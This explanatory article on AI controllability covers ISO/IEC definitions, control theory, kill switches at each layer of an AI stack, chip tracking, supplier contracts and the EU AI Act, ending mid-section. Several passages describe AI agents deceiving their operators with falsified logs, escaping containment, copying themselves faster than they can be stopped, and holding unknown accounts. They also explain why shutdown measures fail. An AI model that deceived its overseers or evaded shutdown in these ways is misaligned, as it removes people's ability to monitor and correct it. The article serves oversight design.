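# Controllability of AI systems: who may intervene in which components, and how reliable takeover mechanisms are designed

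## What it means to control an AI system from outside

Controllability is the property of an AI system that lets someone or something outside it intervene in how it functions, for instance by pausing it, correcting it or shutting it down. Most of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which jointly write voluntary technical standards. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted their 2020 technical report, TR 24028, unchanged as an Indian standard, *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). According to its clause on controllability, designers can make an AI system controllable by giving an operator reliable mechanisms for taking over from it. The clause also lists questions to address first, including "who is offered what control over whose AI systems".

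The clause names four kinds of party. For an assistant that answers customers' questions on a bank's website, the provider is the software firm that built the assistant and sells it under its own name. Another company trained the language model inside the assistant and runs it on its own servers. The clause calls this company the provider of the "constituent AI", or supplier for short. The bank that deploys the assistant, the employee who monitors it and the customer who types a question are all users in a loose sense, although their positions are quite different. The fourth party is the regulator, here the authority that supervises banks.

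Each of them can cause something different to stop. The customer can end one conversation by closing the window. The bank can take the assistant off its website. The firm can withdraw its product from every bank that bought it. The supplier can cut off access to the model, which stops this assistant and every other product that depends on that model. The regulator in this example can only order one of the others to act. So "what control" matters as much as "who". "Offered" matters too, because nobody has any of these powers until a designer builds the means, or a contract or statute grants their use.

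### A definition with two conditions

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification numbered TS 8200, defines controllability as the property that allows a controller to intervene in an AI system's functioning. The definition goes back to an earlier vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). TS 8200 adds two conditions under which a system can have the property:

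- The system can represent its state to a controller, through internal parameters or observable characteristics, well enough for the controller to control it.
- The system can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and these cause it to change state.

In engineering, to control a system means to monitor its output, compare it with the expected output and take corrective action when the two differ. The controller must therefore be able to both observe the system and intervene in it. Someone watching a runaway train on a camera feed cannot stop it, and someone pulling a stop cable from inside a sealed room cannot see when the train needs to stop. Someone who presses a stop button at random once an hour changes the system's state but does not control it, because they are not comparing its output with what is expected.

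A robotic lawnmower is enough to show the rest of the vocabulary. It steers itself around a lawn. It has a red button on its lid, a "return to dock" function in an app, and a radio receiver that listens to a handset. All three are control points, parts of the system's interface where someone can apply a control. In other AI systems control points can sit anywhere from the power supply to the text of an instruction. (The older TR 24028, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, uses the same term for human roles: the decision maker who has the final say, and the domain expert who gives feedback. TS 8200 places control points in the interface, which is the clearer usage.)

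A controller is an authorised human or other external agent that performs a control, here the gardener. Her span of control for a given purpose is the set of control points that serve it. To halt the blade at once, she can use the button or the handset, but not the app function, because with the app the blade keeps turning until the mower reaches its dock. When her shift ends, she logs out of the handset and a colleague logs in. She releases a set of control points and he takes them over, and these two steps make up a transfer of control. As ISO/IEC notes in TS 8200, a transfer does not mean that anyone applies a control. The colleague may stay logged in all afternoon without using the handset. A takeover is a transfer of control from the mower's own navigation.

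A safe state is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. The mower is in a safe state when it stands on level grass with its blade still, but in an unsafe one when it stands on a slope above a pond with its wheels free to roll, even if the blade is still. All states that are not safe, including uncertain ones, count as unsafe. The worst is the out-of-control state, in which the system cannot listen for feasible control instructions or cannot execute them. ISO/IEC lists interrupted communication, defects, a lack of resources and security problems among the causes. Losing the radio link does not put the mower in this state as long as someone can reach a working red button. If the receiver is dead and the button is jammed, the mower is out of control even if it keeps mowing normally.

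ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers the features of controllability, the "what and how", and deliberately "does not presuppose who or what is in charge of the controlling". The controller may be a person or software, and the software may itself use reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to work out its control logic. On this view, a controllable AI system consists of one system that implements the AI and another that implements the controllability, and the second counts as the external agent. "Outside" then means outside the part under control, so a watchdog program on the same circuit board counts as external.

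This is convenient for engineers, since a program can react faster than any person. But it does little to answer the question from 2020, because someone must still be able to correct the watchdog, and the bank's assistant would meet both conditions even if the supplier held every control point and the bank held none.

A highly automated system can also be controllable. In the 2022 vocabulary, ISO/IEC calls a system automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions, and heteronomous if it operates under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight. An autonomous system can modify its own goal or intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. By these definitions, the lawnmower is automated and heteronomous, and so is a driverless car that cannot change its own goal or intended domain of use.

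### The older notion from control theory

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, has a stricter notion with the same name, to which Rudolf Kalman gave its modern form around 1960. It concerns reach: can the available inputs drive the system from any state to any other state in finite time? For a linear system there is an exact test. Write the state at step $k$ as a list $x_k$ of $n$ numbers, and the input as $u_k$:

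$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves when left alone, and $B$ describes where the input enters. Starting from zero, the state after $n$ steps is $Bu_{n-1} + ABu_{n-2} + \dots + A^{n-1}Bu_0$. The inputs can therefore only produce combinations of the columns of

$$\left[\,B,\; AB,\; \dots,\; A^{n-1}B\,\right]$$

and further steps add no new directions. The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank $n$, meaning that its columns span all $n$ dimensions.

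Suppose the lawnmower's state consists of its blade speed $s$ and the wetness $w$ of the soil. Wet grass slows the blade, and the gardener's throttle setting is $u$:

$$s_{k+1} = 0.5\,s_k - 0.1\,w_k + u_k, \qquad w_{k+1} = 0.9\,w_k$$

Here $B = (1, 0)$ and $AB = (0.5, 0)$. Both columns point in the same direction, so the rank is one, but the test requires two. The gardener can set the blade to any speed, but the soil loses a tenth of its wetness at each step regardless.

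Now suppose the model tracks the motor's temperature above that of the air, $m$, instead of the wetness. The temperature follows $m_{k+1} = 0.2\,s_k + 0.9\,m_k$, and the first equation loses its wetness term. Then $AB = (0.5, 0.2)$ and the rank is two. The throttle heats the motor only indirectly, by driving the blade, whose motion heats the motor one step later. From a cold start, an input of 10 followed by an input of −5 (braking) leaves the blade still and the motor two degrees warmer.

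The mower on wet grass fails Kalman's test but can still meet both ISO/IEC conditions, which require only that instructions cause changes of state, not that they can bring about every state. Kalman's notion is less demanding in other ways. It does not require that a controller can infer the state from the outputs, which is a separate property called observability and has its own rank test. It also does not specify who operates the throttle or limit how large an input may be.

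The rank condition needs a linear model of the system, and nobody has an exact one for a large neural network operating in a changing environment. Designers can instead divide the system's behaviour into a manageable number of named states. ISO/IEC TS 8200 recommends that every such state be meaningful to the system's purpose, last long enough for tests, be observable to qualified people through logs or debugging tools, and be reachable through a set of defined operations. The last recommendation is a simpler version of Kalman's question. With five named states, an engineer can check that some sequence of operations leads to each. Safety often depends more on a weaker property, that every state has some sequence of operations leading to a safe one.

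### Neighbouring ideas

Several other standards and disciplines use "control", or a similar word, for different things. The closest is user controllability, which ISO/IEC 25059, *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), classes as an aspect of usability. It is the degree to which a user can appropriately intervene in a system's functioning in a timely manner, so it concerns only the user and depends on timing. A system whose stop command always works but sits four menus deep is controllable but has poor user controllability.

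The two notions are moving closer together. A draft second edition of *Quality models for AI systems*, published by the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), places controllability under "interaction capability" and defines "controller" and "control point" in the same words as TS 8200. Voting on the draft closed on 12 March 2026. According to ISO's project page, *Quality models for AI systems*, the text is still under development and will replace the 2023 edition.

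ISO/IEC TS 8200 distinguishes control of an AI system from "control" in the management sense, which means any measure an organisation uses to influence or restrict a source of risk. A hospital's rule that staff must not paste patient records into a chatbot is a control in the management sense, and may well be the most effective one the hospital has. But the rule does not make the chatbot more controllable, because it neither gives the chatbot an instruction nor changes its state.

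ISO/IEC treats controllability as the technical prerequisite for human oversight, because a person cannot oversee a system that gives no information about its state and does not respond to commands. But controllability does not guarantee oversight, since a plant can fit excellent stop switches and still assign nobody to watch the machine.

A more demanding idea, intervention, comes from workplace design. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) defines an intervention as an exceptional, temporary change to an automated process, after which the automation resumes. Its example is the brake assistant in trucks, which may brake unnecessarily when a car merges closely in front. Some drivers therefore switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset time. The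 assistant would then turn back on and signal that it had done so.

An intervention differs from an emergency stop, which ends the process and may require an awkward restart. It also differs from a reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. Turning the knob on an office coffee machine is an intervention if it makes only the next cup stronger, and a reconfiguration if it makes every later cup stronger too. Herrmann takes repeated use of the same intervention as a sign that someone should reconfigure the system.

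He sorts interventions into six levels, for continuous processes such as driving and for decisions about single cases such as orders in a warehouse.

| Level | What the person does | Continuous process | Single decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts or rejects, then lets the system resume | Pauses automatic parking until children have passed | Delays an order until a storm is over |
| 2 | Takes over in detail, or changes the result | Drives through a construction site | Enters the special requirements of an emergency |
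| 3 | Temporarily changes data, thresholds or rules | Lowers the speed on a scenic stretch | Removes certain goods from priority handling |
| 4 | Makes such a change to explore its effects | Raises an alarm threshold to see whether the alarm was needed | Has a route planner avoid a road to see whether transport gets faster |
| 5 | Makes a change that takes effect in the future | Reduces garden watering for some days | Holds back a type of order until the supplier updates its warranties |
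| 6 | Influences several processes, aware of side effects | Delays several household appliances until the sun is out | Holds an order on which other deliveries depend |

Higher levels require more mental effort, by which Herrmann mainly means more planning. He derived the order from a psychological theory of action and did not test it on people, so it is more useful as a checklist for designers than as a measured scale. Planning is also only one kind of difficulty. A driver who takes the wheel at speed (level 2) has little to plan but almost no time to act, whereas someone who reduces the garden watering (level 5) has plenty of time to decide.

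A permanent shutdown counts as control under TS 8200 but falls outside Herrmann's concept. Herrmann even allows that a system can be configured to end an intervention itself if the intervention might lead to danger. This is hard to reconcile with the ISO/IEC account, in which the controller releases the control points. ISO/IEC also uses the word "intervenability" in standard 25059, for the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or hazard. Permanently switching the system off to prevent harm is an intervention in that sense, but not in Herrmann's.

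The levels also help with explainability, the last of the related concepts. A display that reads "blade on, two metres from the fence" shows the mower's state, while explainability concerns why the mower turned left a moment ago. ISO/IEC treats controllability and explainability as partial substitutes, because controllability can matter most where the technique behind an AI system does not allow full explanations. Herrmann objects that people can intervene only if they can tell where an intervention would apply and what effect it would have. If a self-parking car is about to roll over tree roots, the driver should know whether a camera is dirty or the system is misreading the image.

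Both seem right about different levels. A person can stop the car without a theory of why it is going wrong, but needs one to change a threshold at level 3, since changing the wrong threshold may make matters worse.

### Ability, authority and duty

Everything so far concerns whether an intervention is possible. Whether someone is allowed to intervene and whether someone is required to are two further questions. Suppose the bank's assistant starts promising customers refunds the bank does not owe them.

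The ability, the authority and the duty to stop an AI system can each exist without the other two. A contractor who left a bank last year finds that his administrator's password still works. He could stop the bank's AI assistant within a minute, but he is neither authorised nor obliged to. The banking regulator may suspend the service under a statute, but it has no access to the system and is not obliged to act. An employee in the bank's service centre is contractually responsible for stopping false promises to customers. She can see the conversations on her screen but can't interrupt them, and a house rule reserves that decision for another department.

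The three situations need different fixes. The contractor's access is a security problem, and the bank should cancel his password. The regulator's power works only if someone with access obeys the order. The employee's position is the worst, because she will take the blame for a failure she could see but not prevent. Herrmann calls the powers of review and intervention inseparable, because whoever sees something going wrong must be able to react.

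The ISO/IEC definition of a controller includes authority, through the word "authorized", but not duty. Authority to use a particular control point can be called a control right, and it can come from law, a contract or an organisation's own policy. A technical test can establish that a control point works, but not that the person who holds it has a control right, or that the person with the right will be available when something goes wrong.

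### Cases at the edge of the definition

The definition is hard to apply to a system whose effects continue after it stops. Herrmann describes warehouses in which one AI component decides to reorder goods and another picks the supplier and schedules the transport. Suppose an operator halts the first component an hour after it has ordered ten thousand pumps too many. Both conditions hold, because the component displayed its state, accepted the instruction and stopped. Yet it is not in a safe state as defined, because the pumps are still on their way and its state therefore leads to unwanted consequences.

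One can preserve the definition by defining the system more broadly to include the second component and the shipping orders, then asking whether anyone can instruct the whole system to cancel those orders. This seems the right approach, but it means that a claim of controllability has little meaning without a stated system boundary.

A person can make a self-parking car halt by standing in front of it. This is a simpler version of Herrmann's example, in which the driver places herself between the car and the tree and the car changes direction sooner. Halting the car resembles control from outside because the person is outside the car, wants it to halt, and causes its state to change. A control point may also be a signal-receiving subsystem, and the car's camera receives signals. But the car received no instruction. It detected an obstacle and followed its own rule, as it would have done for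 a rubbish bin. The person also took over no control point, and the car may drive on as soon as she steps aside.

This seems to be influence over the system's surroundings rather than control. Herrmann suggests improving the car so that it recognises her presence as a human intervention and remembers the obstacle after she has gone. That would make the camera a control point, and the designers would then have to decide whose gestures count. The distinction between influence and control is harder to maintain with language models, because the material a model works on and the instructions it is supposed to follow arrive as the same kind of text.

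The hardest case is a copied model that no one can reach. Suppose someone copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, onto rented servers, starts the model there and then loses every password. Suppose also that nobody else knows which servers this person used. The copy fails both conditions, even though its weights are identical to those of the original on the supplier's machines, which still meets both.

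Controllability is therefore a property of the system, not of the weights. Under the definition used in ISO/IEC TS 8200, a complete system includes equipment, facilities and personnel as well as programs. The copy is part of a different system, which has no controller. Nobody can observe the copy's state, so that state is uncertain and counts as unsafe, even if the copy is idle.

If the person who made the copy keeps the passwords, he can see the copy's state and it follows his instructions, while the supplier can do nothing with it. He can control the copy, and he owns or rents everything it runs on. Whether he is a controller depends on the word "authorized", and the definition does not specify who authorizes.

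## Where in a system an intervention can act

Someone who wants to stop an AI system can cut the power to its chips, cancel the password it uses to make payments, or act at one of several layers in between. The layer determines how much else stops and who has to cooperate.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published a scheme for sorting these options in November 2026. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, use "kill switch" for any mechanism that lets an organisation rapidly shut down a process it believes is contributing to ongoing harm, as the emergency systems of refineries do. They describe each switch in three respects:

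- The intervention level is the layer of technology at which the switch acts, such as the network.
- The intervention owner is whoever has technical control of the switch and can carry out an order to use it. This need not be the company that developed or owns the AI.
- The intervention action is what the owner does there. It can be narrow, like disconnecting one chip, or broad, like disconnecting a whole data centre.

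An intervention owner therefore has the ability to stop something, but may lack the authority or the duty to do so.

### From the power supply to the chat window

Electricity and chips are the lowest layer at which an intervention can act. Cutting the power stops every program on the affected machines, including those of uninvolved customers. Switching off a single rack of servers stops it immediately, but if the whole building is disconnected from the grid, its machines may keep running for hours on batteries and generators. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The paper places grid disconnection last in a sequence of six responses to an out-of-control AI, as the least precise and most costly. Power can be restored, but any work the machines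 had not saved is lost.

Many AI companies rent computers through an account with a cloud company. Suspending the account usually stops all its machines within minutes and leaves the stored files intact, so the customer can resume later. This doesn't affect other tenants of the data centre, but it also stops the customer's unrelated software, such as its order database. The data centre's operator also has more selective tools. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists classifying workloads and limiting the links between chips, which large models need to run across many chips at once.

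A network block isolates the AI but leaves it running. A firewall rule can cover a single address and takes seconds to apply or lift. The block fails if any path stays open. Colgan and colleagues note that authorities who want to force a disconnection from outside have to reach many private parties, including internet exchanges and the companies that carry traffic between networks. A complete block also prevents a remote operator from monitoring the system when she most needs to see its state.

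Deleting the file that stores a model's weights does not affect a copy already loaded into the chips' memory, so the model keeps producing answers until someone stops the program. Deleting every copy is irreversible, whereas engineers can return to an earlier version of the weights in minutes and can also undo that change. Further training takes hours to weeks and may alter behaviour that nobody meant to change.

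The inference service is the program that loads the weights, receives requests and returns answers. Other companies' software sends it requests through an application programming interface (API), a channel between programs, and identifies itself with a key. The supplier can slow down or refuse requests made with one key, which affects one customer's products, or withdraw the model, which affects every customer's. Both actions take seconds or minutes and are easy to reverse.

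Filters are separate programs, often small models, that check incoming requests and outgoing answers. Tightening a filter blocks a type of content rather than a customer, and it takes effect with the next request. However, the filter will also refuse some harmless requests.

The system prompt is text that the provider places before every conversation, for instance "never refund more than 50 euros". Anyone with access can change it in seconds and change it back. It is the weakest control point because the model may not follow it.

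A language model on its own only produces text. A second program, called a harness, turns it into an agent. The harness sends the model a task, reads the model's answer to see which tool to use, runs that tool, returns the result to the model, and repeats this loop until the task is done. Pausing the loop prevents any action after the current one and preserves the record of the task, so a person can inspect it and let the agent continue.

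Permissions and credentials determine what those actions can reach. A credential is a password, key or temporary token that a service accepts as proof of identity. Cancelling an agent's credential for payments stops its payments but not its emails. Some services check only whether a temporary token has expired, so a cancelled token may keep working until it expires. Security specialists quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* recommend giving each agent permissions for specific tasks and its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it. If an agent shares an employee's identity, cancelling its access may lock out the employee too. Cancelling credentials also requires a complete list of the agent's accounts, and Colgan and colleagues warn that an agent may hold accounts no human knows about.

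The user interface is the top layer. A stop button in a chat window acts immediately and affects one conversation. In some products, however, it stops only the display of the answer, while the server finishes the task.

Interventions nearer the top of this stack are generally narrower and easier to undo, but they depend on more software working as intended. Cutting power to a chip stops every program running on it, even a model that does not follow its system prompt.

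### Matching the switch to the incident

Feldgoise and colleagues argue that different incidents need different switches. If a criminal misuses a commercial model through an ordinary account, the supplier can block the criminal's network address, restrict their API access or block the harness they use. If an agent has escaped a contained environment without its deployer knowing, several broader switches may be needed, with more coordination among their owners. The greater disruption may be justified in that case.

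They suggest that before anyone gives an order, someone has to establish where the incident originates, which mechanism or combination of mechanisms would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. These questions are sensible but take time to answer during an incident, so a list of switches, owners and phone numbers is much more useful if it is prepared beforehand.

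### A refund agent and its control points

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A software firm built the agent and runs its harness in a cloud account. The language model belongs to a supplier, which hosts it on its own machines. The shop has given the agent credentials for the shop's mailbox and its account with a payment company.

The last column of the table shows what changes if the firm switches to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and runs it on chips in its own cloud account.

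| Control point | What using it stops | Holder with the hosted model | Holder with downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and chips under the model | Everything on those machines | Supplier | Cloud company |
| Firm's cloud account | The harness and the firm's other software | Software firm, cloud company | The same two, who can now stop the model too |
| Network | The agent's contact with the model, payments and email | Software firm, cloud company; supplier at its own end | Software firm, cloud company |
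| Weights | The behaviour of this version of the model | Supplier, for all customers | Software firm, for its own copy |
| Inference service | All the firm's agents, or every product that uses the model | Supplier; the firm can cancel its own key | Software firm, for its own agents |
| Filters | One type of request or answer | Supplier; the firm can add its own | Software firm, if it installs any |
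| System prompt | Whatever the new text forbids, if the model follows it | Software firm | Unchanged |
| Harness | All further actions of the agent | Software firm; the shop, if it has a pause button | Unchanged |
| Payment credential | New refunds | Shop, payment company | Unchanged |
| Mailbox credential | New emails | Shop, email company | Unchanged |
| Chat window | One conversation | Customer | Unchanged |

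At nine one evening, the agent starts accepting forged receipts and approves forty refunds an hour. An employee of the shop notices at eleven. Cancelling the payment credential is the narrowest intervention that stops the losses, and she can do it herself, but the agent would keep emailing customers that their money is on its way. Pausing the harness stops both the refunds and the emails, provided the software firm gave the shop a button for it. If the supplier blocked the firm's key, the agents of all the firm's other clients would stop too, and the shop has no contract with the supplier.

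For a financial agent that routes transactions improperly, TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes both disabling the agent and blocking all its API access until someone has restored the last known good configuration. This combination also seems right for the shop.

In the hosted version, the software firm can intervene in only part of the system. The blogger Goryachev writes that a company running an agent on someone else's model has the authority to shut down only its own integration. It can take the agent offline, but the supplier controls the model's behaviour.

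### What the supplier loses with open weights

If the firm runs the model from downloaded weights, the supplier loses every control point the table lists for it. The supplier can publish a corrected version, but the firm has to choose to install it. The supplier also receives no requests, so it can't see what the agent is doing. For the supplier, the agent no longer meets either ISO/IEC condition for controllability.

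The refund agent remains controllable. The shop can still cancel the credentials, and the software firm has more control points than before. The firm also no longer has to worry that the supplier will withdraw the model overnight. Open weights remove the supplier as a controller, which matters little if the firm is honest and competent. It matters more if whoever downloaded the weights is the source of the harm, because the supplier was best placed to refuse them service, and only outsiders such as the cloud company and the payment company can still intervene.

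Closed weights can lead to the same result. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a developer licenses its unpublished weights to a mid-sized firm, which trains the model further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased machines. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no operational control over the agent. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations and feeds the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The firm could shut the agent down but sees no reason to, and the developer has only a contractual right.

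### Why stopping the model may not be enough

Suppose the shop's agent has approved eighty refunds by eleven o'clock, and the payment company collects refunds during the day and sends them out at midnight. Cancelling the credential prevents further refunds, but the eighty already in the queue will go out unless someone removes them. The emails are already in customers' inboxes. The agent has also asked a warehouse agent to send replacement goods. Another company runs that agent on another model, and it is still issuing packing orders. Stopping the refund model doesn't affect the queued refunds, the emails or the packing orders. Each process has its own control points, and half-finished actions have to be reversed separately.

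In May 2026, RubyGems, a public registry of Ruby code, received more than 2,000 malicious packages. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive of the software company ThoughtSpot, researchers attributed the packages to a swarm of autonomous OpenAI agents. Shutting down such a swarm would not remove its packages from the registry. Only the registry's administrators can do that, and their removal of a package does not delete copies people have already installed.

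Ordinary reliability engineering can also undo an intervention. Web services run several copies of a program so that a fault in one does not interrupt the service, and supervising software restarts any copy that stops. An engineer who kills one process may find a new one in its place seconds later, so she has to change the number of copies that the supervising software maintains. Some firms also set up their agents to switch to a second supplier's model when the first doesn't respond. If the first supplier blocks such an agent's key, the agent just moves to the second. Anyone with a backup of the weights can restart a model that its owner has deleted.

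An agent that copies itself would be even harder to stop. Colgan and colleagues write that switching it off is unlikely to work if it can re-establish itself on other machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

Jason Rebholz, who heads the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before switching it off. Both work for companies that sell security products, but their argument against a single switch for all AI is sound. It applies much less to a shop that wants to stop its own refund agent. Rebholz recommends that companies control their own agents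 and keep other people's agents out.

### Controls built into chips

Hardware is an attractive control point because every copy of a model needs chips to run on, whoever holds the weights. PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions* reports that in 2024 a group that included researchers from Cambridge, Oxford, Georgetown and OpenAI proposed kill switches and remote lockouts in AI hardware. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* reports that the group considered chips the best "choke point", partly because so few companies make them.

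The most developed chip-level technology in 2026 shows where a chip is, but can't stop it. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips. The reply time limits the distance, since no signal travels faster than light:

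$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres from the server. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least about 16 milliseconds to answer a server there. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from a computer near the server.

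CSET researchers compared ping-based checks with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating chips. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all their criteria. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings, although he adds that pings have serious limitations.

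Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool verifies which chips a data centre has and where they are. It covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool. In September, Nvidia also launched Sentry, which is designed to monitor agents and quarantine any that leave their boundaries. IT Brew counts Sentry as hardware-level protection.

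In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed that bill. The version that a House committee approved in March would apply the requirement within a year of enactment and would accept periodic on-site audits. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that predictable audits give smugglers time to move the chips.

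The Chip Security Act would not create an off switch. CAIS Action Fund's campaign page supporting the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause saying it should not be read as requiring mechanisms "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That would give whoever issues the licences a true control point. How fast it worked would depend on how often a chip had to verify its licence.

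In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers made a more radical proposal to replace production of today's AI chips, for perhaps ten years, with production of chips that can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. One of them told Nautilus, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, that such chips could even be set to run only approved models. These chips are not yet in production, and the proposal would not change the ones already in data centres.

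The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection has weakened. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm his account, but Nvidia's own tool already locates chips on a large scale. It is less clear how well such checks would withstand a determined smuggler. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* supports the bill but concedes that checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, and that such hardware would probably need significant further research.

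Objections about trust are harder to answer. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject "Kill Switches" For AI*, warned that users at home and abroad would fear a unilateral shutdown by the US government. In DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology trade association ITI argues that even mandatory tracking would push foreign customers towards other countries' products. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* adds that any tracking system would be a security weakness. This last objection is stronger for a remote off switch than for tracking, because someone who stole the switch's key could shut down a hospital's computers rather than just learn where chips are.

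Chip-level controls also stop everything a chip is running, harmful or not, when it lacks a valid licence. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. As Colgan and colleagues point out, the sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. Chip controls may thus work best against large training projects and least well against a small model copied to a few ordinary machines.

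## What model suppliers and system providers may do

When one firm supplies a model and another builds a system on it, each can change how the system behaves. For the online shop's refund agent, the supplier can update the model, filter its answers, slow them down, suspend a customer or retire the model. The software firm that built the agent can rewrite the prompt, remove a tool or switch to a fallback model, but it can't change the weights. Some suppliers sell extra training as a service, but they do the training themselves and usually keep the resulting weights on their own machines.

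Suppose the supplier replaces the model with a version that is better at most tasks but more easily fooled by forged receipts. The firm tested its prompt on the old version, so its test results no longer apply. It can tighten the prompt, require a person to approve large refunds, or go back to the old version if the supplier still offers it. Many suppliers sell dated versions that stay the same until the supplier retires them, so the firm knows when it will have to switch. A fallback model needs its own tests, because a prompt written for one model may work badly on another.

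### How contracts turn abilities into rights

A supplier is able to cut off a customer, and the contract gives it the right to do so. Under the 2025 standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were similar on this point, customers accepted a usage policy listing forbidden uses and were responsible for their own users' compliance. The supplier could suspend access if the customer broke the policy, if there was a security risk, or if the law forbade the service. Both companies also barred customers from using their services to build competing models, so these rights protect the supplier's business as well as the public.

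Under its terms, Anthropic promised only reasonable efforts to give notice of a suspension and excluded liability for any resulting losses. If such a supplier blocks the software firm, the firm and the shop bear the losses. A careful firm therefore promises the shop no more than the supplier has promised the firm. It also has to pass the usage policy on to the shop, because the supplier can suspend the firm for what the shop does.

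### The European Union's rules for the supply chain

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates some of these relationships. It uses "provider" both for a company that offers a complete AI system and for one that offers a general-purpose model, called the supplier in the examples above. It bans some AI practices and allows high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, only if they meet detailed requirements.

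Suppose the software firm sells a ranking tool of this kind, which makes it the provider. Under Article 25, another company takes over that role, with all its duties, in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the tool, as a staffing agency might. (A contract may still divide the duties differently.)
- It substantially modifies the tool, and the tool remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, for instance by using a customer-service assistant to screen applicants.

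The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider the necessary information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk system.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies a model or another component for it to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Companies that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

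Article 53 applies whether or not the finished system is high-risk. The supplier of a general-purpose model must document its abilities and limits, keep the documentation up to date and give it to companies that build on the model. The documentation includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses and maximum input length, as well as the technical means of integrating it. Suppliers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk.

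Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to believe its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform distributors and deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

The provider may be unable to make the correction itself. If the ranking tool discriminates because of something in the model's weights, the provider can filter the results, switch models or take the tool off the market. None of the three articles obliges the supplier to keep a model running or to announce its retirement. The written agreement under Article 25 is the obvious place to ask for both commitments, although a small provider has little bargaining power against a large supplier.

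As of December 2026, only Article 53 applies. It took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Articles 20 and 25 were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them, along with the other high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

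### The dispute over Claude in US defence systems

In 2026, Anthropic and the US defence department, now also called the Department of War, litigated the company's usage limits in two courts. They disputed, among other things, whether a supplier could alter or disable a model that the military was already running. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the evidence on this point.

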